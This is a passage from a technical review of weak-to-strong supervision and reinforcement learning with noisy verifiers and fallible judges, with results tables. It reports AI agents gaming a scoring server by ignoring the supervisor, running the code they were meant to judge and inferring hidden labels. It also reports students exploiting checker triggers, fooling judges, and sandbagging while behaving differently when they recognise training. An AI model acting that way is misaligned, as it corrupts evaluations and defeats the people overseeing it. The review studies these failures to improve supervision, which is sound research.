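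The method also needs P(IK) to remain accurate on tasks unlike the one it learned from. A standard measure is the AUC, the chance that P(IK) is higher for a randomly chosen question the student gets right than for a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. After training on ARC, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on GSM8K itself raised this only to 0.69, so P(IK) was a poor predictor of which mathematics problems the student would get right, even when correct answers were available for training. This is a serious limitation because weak supervision matters most on hard tasks where correct answers are scarce.

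### Reading reliability from the teacher's activations

The supervisor may also provide information about which of its labels are wrong, most obviously through its stated confidence. Burns and colleagues had little success using this confidence to select labels. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

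In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used the weak teacher's activations, the numbers computed inside the model, to decide which of its labels to trust. They trained a small neural network on a dataset with known answers to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the teacher's final-layer activations at the answer's last token. The network then scored the teacher's labels on the target task, and the student trained only on the labels with the highest scores.

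The next table gives accuracy in percent for some of their model pairs. "Random labels" means an unfiltered selection of weak labels. The last column shows the accuracy of a student trained on the same number of correct labels.

| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | Random labels | Labels the teacher is confident in | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
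| General knowledge, OLMo 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen 1.7B → 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report how much of the improvement from correct labels each method recovers, measured from the untrained student's performance. PGR is measured from the teacher's performance instead, so the two measures can differ greatly. For the larger OLMo student on general knowledge, random weak labels recover 12% of the improvement and the trust function recovers 96%. Their PGRs would be 0.83 and 0.99, because the student was far ahead of its teacher before training.

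On some general knowledge benchmarks, the trust function did suspiciously well. It separated right from wrong labels perfectly on OpenBookQA, even though its Qwen teacher averaged only 52.6% across the five benchmarks. The teacher may have seen these public questions in pretraining, and its activations may have reflected that. The AUC on SocialIQA, another of the benchmarks, was a more ordinary 0.76. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose chess for their closer analysis partly to avoid this kind of contamination.

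#### How weak labels can beat correct ones

On chess, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student learned more from filtered weak labels than from the same number of correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles, scoring 44.1% against 39.9%. The difference came more from the choice of puzzles than from the labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student on the official solutions to the puzzles that the trust function had selected, it scored 43.6%. A fair ceiling for this student is therefore closer to 44% than to 40%.

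The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that doesn't explain the gain either. A random selection with the same mix of difficulty helped the smaller students, but the 14-billion-parameter student scored 35.9%, lower than with ordinary random labels. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the official solution, and a chess engine rated many of these as equally good or better.

Training on random weak labels already brought this student to 38.1%, although its teacher solved only 6.9% of puzzles. The student scored zero before training because it didn't write moves in the required format, so even bad labels may have helped mainly by teaching it that format.

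Filtering also needs a large supply of questions. The trust function kept 50,000 chess labels, about 95% of them correct. A teacher that is right 6.9% of the time would have to label roughly 690,000 puzzles to produce those 47,500 or so correct moves, even if the filter kept every correct one.

A trained student can become the next teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues passed labels up a chain of Qwen models and filtered the labels at each step. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. Burns and colleagues had found that intermediate models helped in chess without a filter, but they saw only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

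Like P(IK), a trust function needs correct answers on a related task. One trained on general knowledge questions worked on other multiple-choice benchmarks, but one trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

### A search by nine AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. In the main experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared findings on a forum. A remote server scored their predictions against hidden correct answers. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) later applied the approach to failures such as deception and sycophancy.

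The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was much more capable, the supervisor still did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. They built three tasks, all with two possible answers:

- **Chat preference:** which of two replies is better.
- **Mathematics:** whether a solution is correct.
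- **Code:** whether a program is correct.

Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it, which for code meant harder problems. The agents did their main search on chat preference, where Wen and colleagues had found the fewest shortcuts.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain training on weak labels and training only on confident ones. Their best PGR on chat preference was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 total agent-hours. This comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

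The agents did better when each began from a different, loosely described direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still achieved almost three times the human researchers' PGR.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. Some resemble ideas that had failed elsewhere. One method, which reached 0.75, keeps the half of the training data whose weak labels best fit the student's internal features, judged partly by whether similar examples have the same label. EleutherAI had used similar signals to drop the 10% of labels that fitted worst, and its students did worse than with plain training. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear what caused the different results.

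#### Looking for consistent answers

The method that reached 0.93 relies on the fact that swapping the order of two replies should not change which one is better.

The method begins by showing the untrained student every pair in both orders. A simple classifier, or probe, then searches the student's internal features for a pattern that picks the same item in both orders. The search needs no labels, but it can't determine which side of the pattern means "better", so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.

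Next, the method assigns each weak label a sampling weight. A label that agrees with the probe gets a weight equal to the higher of the two confidences, and one that disagrees gets a very small weight. The student is then fine-tuned in the ordinary way for one pass on data sampled with these weights.

The last stage of training uses no labels. The method makes a small random change to some of the student's parameters, tries the opposite change, and moves the parameters in whichever direction scores better on 200 unlabelled comparisons. The score is the student's consistency multiplied by its confidence.

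For example, suppose the student gives reply A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and gives reply B a 20% chance when B comes first. The second verdict implies an 80% chance for A, so A's two probabilities differ by 0.1 and the consistency is 0.9. Confidence is 0 at a probability of 50% and 1 at 100%, so 90% counts as 0.8. The score is consistency times confidence, or 0.72. A student that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first has a consistency of only 0.2 and scores 0.16.

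The method repeats the whole process with 16 random seeds and averages the resulting students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

The method uses the weak labels only to pick the direction of the probe and guide one pass of training, and relies on the student's own judgement for the rest. That judgement can be consistent without being correct, as it would be if the student always preferred the longer reply. The method therefore depends on the student having a better pattern that the probe can find.

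#### Estimating when the weak labeller errs

A second method, which reached 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence and weighs it against the student's own opinion.

The untrained student first judges every comparison under several differently worded prompts and with the replies in both orders. The method uses the student's average verdict as a prior, the probability that reply A is better before the weak label is considered. It then estimates how often the weak labeller picks A when A is better and how often it picks A when A is worse. Both rates vary between comparisons, depending on the labeller's confidence, the student's average verdict, how stable that verdict is across prompts, and whether the two models agree.

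Suppose the student's prior for A is 0.2 and the weak labeller picks A. On comparisons like this one, the labeller picks A in 70% of the cases where A is better and 40% of those where it is worse. Among 100 such comparisons, A is better in 20, and the labeller picks it in 14 of those. A is worse in the other 80, and the labeller picks it in 32 of them. A is therefore better in only 14 of the 46 cases where the labeller picks it:

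$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.14}{0.46} \approx 0.30.$$

The student trains on a target of about 0.30, so the label raises the probability of A without reversing the student's prediction. If the labeller's rates were 95% and 5%, the same label would give a target of 0.83 and reverse the prediction. If the two rates were equal ($J = 0$), the label would carry no information and the target would stay at 0.2.

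The method softens or sharpens these probabilities and trains the student on them. It then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the labeller's error rates, recalculates the targets and repeats the cycle once more.

The calculation is sound if the prior and the two rates are right, but the method has no correct answers to estimate them from. It chooses the rates that best explain the weak labels, given the student's predictions. If the student is confidently wrong about some kind of comparison, the method can treat an accurate labeller as unreliable and discount its good labels. Li and Cai's two-world example has the same problem, because unlabelled data can't show which of two disagreeing models is correct.

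#### How the scoring affected the result

Some agents raised their scores without finding a better way to learn from weak labels. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. On the code task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest, or used the scoring server's responses to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and fixing one often led to another. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

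Disqualification doesn't remove a subtler problem, which is that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods rather than for measuring how well the chosen one performs. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents budgeted their submissions.

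When researchers test many methods and report the best score, that score tends to be too high, even when no method cheats. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.90, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score would be about 1.03 on average. Random error of this size could not account for a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes the last few hundredths meaningless. Repeated scoring can also favour methods that suit one dataset and pair of models, and that bias is harder to estimate.

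Each student learned from weak labels, but the agents used scores that contained information from the correct answers to choose how it learned. A developer who lacks correct answers for a task would have to find a method on tasks that can be checked, and that method would also have to work on the task without them.

#### Which methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tested this by applying two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They could retune the settings for each task but not change the methods. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the researchers' best result on code. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

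The second method failed on code because it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there than on mathematics. The Bayes calculation shows how this could happen, since a method that relies on a poor prior will overrule labels it should have kept. Using that calculation in training Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, produced no significant gain.

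## Experiments: reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors in a verifier's marks slow a student's learning but don't change the level it eventually reaches, as long as $J$ is positive, meaning the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. To test this, researchers corrupt a trusted verifier's marks during training, then score the trained student with the uncorrupted verifier.

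### Random errors in programming and mathematics

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results of individual programs. Each run made two passes through the problems, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the student solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

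| $J$ | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction of learning. The difference between the two runs at 0.3 also fits the theory, in which accepting wrong answers slows a student more than rejecting correct ones while most of its answers are wrong.

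The speed of the collapse fits less well. With a $J$ of 0.3, the student gained only two or three points of accuracy, but with a $J$ of −0.1 it lost almost all of its accuracy in the same time. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing student wrote longer and longer programs. The training software gives zero reward to any program over the length limit, which would have lowered $J$ further.

These runs can't show whether noise changes only the speed of learning. Accuracy rose throughout training whenever $J$ was positive, but training stopped after 1,410 updates, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what accuracy the slower students would eventually have reached.

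Some students learn well from much worse rewards. In a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Averaged over all questions, $J$ was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half of the questions, which makes $J$ zero, the student did not learn.

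A high score on MATH-500 is not always evidence that a Qwen model learned from its rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so they should not have helped. They did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain from them disappeared on a newer competition.

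Researchers disagree about what caused the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test in pretraining, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations are that the model was already strong, or that the gain came from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen model, and it failed to learn at 50%, which suggests that their rewards did matter.

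### Flipping one answer or the whole group

When Lv and colleagues flipped a question, every answer to it was marked incorrectly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared such errors with errors that affect one answer at a time. They trained two open models on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per group and three tests per problem. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The table shows the best average reward on 90 held-out problems when 10% of the marks were wrong.

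| Errors in training | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole groups flipped | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Single answers flipped | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results flipped | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping whole groups lowered performance by less than one point, while the finer-grained errors lowered it by three to five. A given program's expected reward is the same in all three noisy settings, so the difference must come from how GRPO uses the rewards.

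GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Flipping every reward in a group reverses every comparison between its answers but leaves the spread unchanged. Doing this to 10% of groups reduces the average push towards right answers to 80% of its normal strength. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers weakens the push by the same factor, and can also widen the spread, which weakens it further.

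For example, suppose a student is right 90% of the time. With correct marks, right answers score 3.33 higher than wrong ones on average. Flipping every mark in 10% of groups reduces this gap to 2.67, and flipping 10% of marks individually reduces it to 2.08. If the student were right half the time, both kinds of error would reduce the gap equally.

When every answer in a group is right, flipping all the marks gives every answer a reward of zero, so the student learns nothing, just as it would with correct marks. Flipping one mark gives only that answer a zero, and training strongly discourages it. These effects cancel out on average, but they make the updates noisier.

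Plesner and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B only twice and GLM4 9B once for each of the finer-grained errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They studied whole-group flips more thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each error rate. Late in training, the average reward was within one point of the clean runs at error rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. Given the uncertainty, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. The best reward was 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%.

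Even at a 50% error rate, the student improved from 0.487 before training to 0.599. Plesner and colleagues did not corrupt the part of the reward that penalized answers without a properly marked block of code, so the student could still learn the format. Some of the gain at lower error rates may also have come from formatting.

### When random errors lower the final score

Several experiments found large losses at values of $J$ that should only have slowed the student down. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% with a correct verifier, but only 80.0% with one that rejected half of all right answers at random. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped rewards at random for several models and, according to Gupta and Joshi, saw losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, which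 makes $J$ 0.4.

A fixed training budget may explain OLMo's loss. Every run lasted 500 updates with a shrinking learning rate, so a student that started slowly had little chance to catch up. The theory also predicts that wrongly rejected answers do the most damage late in training. When the student is 90% accurate, a verifier that accepts half of the wrong answers gives a training signal 2.3 times as strong as one that rejects half of the right answers, although $J$ is 0.5 for both. OLMo did score higher with wrongly accepted answers, at 87.4%, than with wrongly rejected ones. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did the opposite, scoring 82.2% with wrongly accepted answers and 84.1% with wrongly rejected ones, but it levelled off well below 90% even with correct rewards.

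El Mansouri and colleagues penalised their students for drifting from the starting model. With this penalty, reward noise lowers the final score even in theory. Their runs also had a fixed length and no clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so some of the drop in score came from the training setup.

El Mansouri and colleagues also tested their correction for random errors on existing reward models, and it raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The gain in mathematics is large enough to be useful, though estimating the error rates requires a set of reliably marked answers.

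Llama-3.1-8B may have collapsed because it is hard to train. A short budget would have left it with a small gain, and a penalty would have held it near its starting point, so neither explains the collapse. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiment, the model's average reward peaked at 0.658 with correct marks and fell to 0.505 by the end of training. With the marks flipped in 10% of groups, it peaked at 0.651 and fell to 0.542. If Llama was similarly unstable on mathematics, noise may have hastened a decline that would have happened anyway, but nobody has tested this directly.

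Wrong answer keys differ from random errors because they cause the same question to be marked wrongly in the same way every time. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. One method of correcting for random errors failed here even with the true error rates.

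### Errors that a student can learn to trigger

The main experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested errors that depend on what the student writes. Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added a rule that made the checker wrong in a specific way. The table shows accuracy after training. Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2% under the same sampling settings.

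| Rule added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Reject answers that use a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The students overcame the wrongful rejections by abandoning the rejected format. This worked even when the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

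Wrongful acceptances were much more harmful. With "Certainly", the student learned to begin its answers with the word and otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic. But once every answer contained the word, they all earned the same reward, so the student had nothing more to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising well short of what it could have reached.

With "python", the student learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. It had no way to run the program, so that output was usually wrong. The checker accepted it anyway, and the student stopped doing the arithmetic.

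An error that affects fewer answers can also do more damage. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted numbers close to the correct answer so that it accepted only close numbers on one side. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but students trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. They probably learned from the one-sided error to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

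The results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. But real verifiers are likely to have several errors at once, and these may interact in ways the arithmetic task does not capture.

### How often the student reaches the trigger, and how much it pays

A student can't exploit an error that it never encounters. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during the experiment's training, so the faulty checker didn't harm its training.

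To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, they ran about 60 more experiments on OLMo, each with a different three-word trigger phrase that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. For each phrase, they measured what they call the conditional advantage, which is positive if answers containing the phrase are actually right more often than the student's other answers to the same question, and negative if they are right less often. The table gives four examples.

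| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Answers containing either of the first two phrases were equally poor, but only the more common phrase caused a collapse. The student wrote four answers to each question, and "reason step by" appeared in roughly 42% of these groups of four, compared with about 22% for "let me verify". Training reinforced the common phrase until the student only repeated its instructions and never gave an answer. The rarer phrase disappeared as the student learned to write correct answers, which seldom contained it.

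When a phrase went with good answers, the student's performance plateaued whether the phrase was initially common or rare. Learning to answer correctly made the phrase more frequent, so even a rare one eventually became common. The student kept most of its skill but stopped improving once the checker accepted nearly everything.

How much reward an error gives on average also affects whether the student learns to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error occur only some of the time. When it occurred half the time, the student did not exploit it, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with a correct checker. This is probably because a wrong answer with the trigger then received an average reward of 0.5, so doing the arithmetic yielded more reward once the student was right more than half the time. When the error occurred 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began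 to recover after about 100 updates. If the error always occurs, doing the arithmetic can never yield more reward than using the trigger.

Using a correct checker for every tenth update was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for every second update. The students usually kept writing the trigger, but they combined it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so in effect they learned only from the correct one.

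A student does not always learn to exploit a grader that accepts some wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. This inflated the student's reward in training, but its accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 updates.

### Weaker and stronger judges

The researchers chose the trigger in the arithmetic experiments, but a language model acting as judge has triggers that nobody designed, and students can find them. Gupta and Joshi report one run in which 94% of a student's outputs became the same stock phrase, with no solution, because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into answers with no content. Models that score each step of the reasoning can also fail. One small student trained on such scores fell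 from 71% to 31% on school mathematics problems.

In the experiment with ten runs, retraining the judge on known failures reduced its wrongful acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented every collapse that these errors had caused. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A more capable judge can greatly improve the student's results. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the same Python problems with a judge that predicted whether each program would pass its tests, without running it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the student's average reward on real tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when real tests supplied the rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the scores the judge gave it rose.

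The student trained with the smaller judge still did better than before training, when its reward was 0.487. Both judges approved more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one's approvals were more often wrong. Plesner and colleagues caution that they ran each judge only once. They also measured each judge on its own student's answers, so the figures don't show how the two would compare on the same programs.

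In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the student worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because accuracy doesn't measure whether a student can exploit the judge's errors. In other studies, replacing a rule-based verifier with a much more accurate one improved the student by only 0.8 points, and a judge that worked through a checklist trained better students than reward models that scored higher on a benchmark.

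A better judge also can't make up for bad grading criteria. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models graded medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the student had not actually met grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. But when other models compared the answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The student had learned to satisfy criteria that did not capture what made an answer good.

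Students trained with judges that reason before scoring have learned to write answers that fool both the judge and the more capable model used to evaluate the students. When this happens, a rising score from the evaluator is not evidence that the student has improved, so it can be hard to tell whether even a strong judge has worked.

### Students that hold back

A capable model might also sandbag, which means doing a task worse than it can while producing work that looks acceptable to a weak supervisor. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak supervision could restore such a model's full performance. The researchers came from MATS (a fellowship programme for AI safety research), Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic.

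In a study described by The Decoder, an AI news site, one team trained the student, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to hold back on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The student gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when its instructions called for them. A second team tried to undo this with supervision from weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The first team knew the second team's methods and could prepare the student to resist them.

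Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the student's full performance. With Llama as the supervisor, it recovered only 40% on mathematics. The supervisor's answers were often wrong, but they were real attempts at the problems, and imitating them stopped the student from giving deliberately wrong answers. When the supervisor was much weaker, imitation did not recover the student's full performance.

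Reinforcement learning by itself almost always failed. The student could already write convincing wrong answers, and the weak supervisor rewarded them. On competition mathematics, nearly all of these runs produced no real improvement.

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with Llama as the supervisor. After fine-tuning, the student sometimes wrote good answers, which reinforcement learning could then amplify. The combination also worked on a student that had already learned to deceive its supervisor, because fine-tuning weakened the student's ability to deceive.

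The second team also had ten problems with answers they knew to be correct. Fine-tuning on these alone recovered 83% to 99% of performance. Ten examples are far too few to teach competition mathematics, so the student must have kept the ability. Reinforcement learning on the same ten problems failed because the student's attempts never differed enough from its wrong answers to produce correct ones.

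These results depended on the student being unable to distinguish training from deployment. When Ryd and colleagues gave it clues to tell them apart, it could answer well in training and still hold back in deployment. The Decoder reports that, with Llama as the supervisor, the share of performance recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the holding back, but reinforcement learning then partly restored it. A student that answers correctly whenever it recognises training already earns high rewards, so it has no incentive to change how it behaves in deployment.

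This condition may be difficult to meet, since newer models are getting better at recognising tests. Ryd and colleagues also instilled the student's behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, and it may have been easier to remove than a habit a model developed by itself. Each task required a single short answer, whereas a long programming or research project would offer many more chances to introduce a subtle mistake.

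## Experiments: a model taught by itself with the help of a critique or an answer

On-policy distillation usually needs a second, more capable model as the teacher, which scores each token of the student's own answer. On-policy self-distillation replaces that model with a copy of the student that is given extra text, such as a critique of the student's answer or a worked solution. Researchers call this text privileged information because the student never receives it. The copy is no more capable than the student, so the quality of its supervision depends on the text.

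### How a model becomes its own teacher

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a version of the method for mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student reads the problem and writes an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads the problem, the worked solution, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and then the student's answer. It writes nothing itself.
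3. At each position in the student's answer, the copy gives a probability for every possible next token. The student does the same without the solution.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, while the copy stays as it was.

One of their example problems is to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. Suppose the student writes that the derivative is $6x - 2$, having given the minus sign a probability of 30%. The copy has been shown the solution, which gives the derivative as $6x + 2$, so it might give the minus sign 2% and a plus sign 97%. Training then makes the student more likely to write the plus sign at this point without seeing the solution.

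If the copy used the same prompt and settings as the student, their probabilities would start out identical and the student would have nothing to learn.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, and its score on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from 36.7% to 43.9%. For each problem, the student wrote one answer of at most 1,024 tokens, whereas GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The 43.9% was the best score at any point in training. Robert and Qader (2026) note in their review of the method, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that the score at the end was 41.1%.

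### A weak model writes the critique

Jin and colleagues used critiques from a weaker model as the extra text. A weak model that mislabels a problem may still write a useful critique of the student's answer. A bad critique also affects the stronger student model less directly than a bad label does, because the student can ignore it.

In each epoch, the student writes eight answers to every question, the weak critic critiques each one, and the student revises its answers. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. A frozen copy of the current student then reads the question and the critique, and scores the student's original answer token by token. After training on these scores, the student writes new answers and the critic critiques those, so the critiques address the student's current mistakes.

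| | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak critic | Qwen3-1.7B | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) |
| Student | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) |
| Training questions | 129 | 2,500 |
| Score before training | 38.2% | 61.6% |
| Best score during training | 42.7% | 68.7% |
| Score at the end | 39.3% | 68.7% |

The gain on science questions is weak evidence because the test had only 121 questions and most of the gain had disappeared by the last epoch. The gain on following instructions is more convincing, at about two thirds of what the same student gained when it could read critiques and revise its answers during the test.

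Jin and colleagues compared their trained students with the untrained ones, not with students trained on the weak model's labels, so the results don't show that critiques work better than labels. The filter also uses correct answers, which gives critiques an advantage over weak labels. Applying the same filter to revisions made without a critique would show how much the critic contributed.

The filter matters because misleading critiques can make the student do worse. In Jin and colleagues' test with reused critiques, the untrained student without a critique answered 74.8% of the graduate-level science questions correctly at least once in four attempts. This fell to 68.2% with a misleading critique and rose to 80.3% with one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The helpful critiques may have contained general advice, but because the questions were multiple-choice, some may have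 just pointed to the right option.

#### Using a weak model's mistakes without training

A weak model's failures can also help a stronger model that receives no training. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answer about 15,000 mathematics questions, and kept the wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini sorted the mistakes into types and wrote a critique of each answer. When a larger Qwen model gets a new question, its prompt includes up to five of these wrong answers with their critiques, chosen to cover the smaller models' most common types of mistake.

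With this prompt, a 72-billion-parameter model solved 84.0% of the problems in MATH, a standard dataset. It solved 80.5% when the prompt instead contained five correctly answered examples, and 83.2% when it took a majority vote over five answers. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the critiques used about a fifth fewer tokens than the vote.

Wu and colleagues found that large and small models in the same family make similar types of mistakes in similar proportions. This similarity is a drawback when a weak model supplies the labels, because a student that shares its supervisor's errors is less likely to correct them. In this experiment, it makes the small models' mistakes a useful guide to the large model's. However, the experiment provides little evidence about weak models as critics, because the small models supplied only the mistakes and GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques.

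### When a good solver is a bad teacher

A worked solution contains much more information than a critique, and it greatly improves the copy's own performance. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, tested whether it also makes the copy a better teacher. They used the solutions to 725 competition problems to prepare three kinds of extra text: the full solution, a plan, and a list of subproblems. The middle column shows how many of the 725 problems Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved at least once in eight attempts while reading each text. The last column shows how students trained with that text scored on AIME 2025, when given only the questions.

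| Extra text | Problems solved with the text | Trained student's score without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (no training) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan | 99.4% | 56% |
| Subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

All three texts made the copy much better at solving problems, but none improved the student. It is less clear that they made the student worse, because the drop from 66% to 56% is only three questions on a 30-question test. In a later comparison on four competitions, a student trained with full solutions averaged 65.9%, the same as before training.

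The trained students sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when their prompt contained no solution. To see what kind of text the copy had favored, Du and colleagues looked at tokens to which one model gave at least seven times the probability that the other did. These made up 1.15% of all tokens but accounted for about a third of the total disagreement between the models. Du and colleagues then had the copy continue the student's text from these points. Within 16 tokens, 64 continuations contained signs of a correction, such as "an error", while 507 explicitly mentioned the hidden text.

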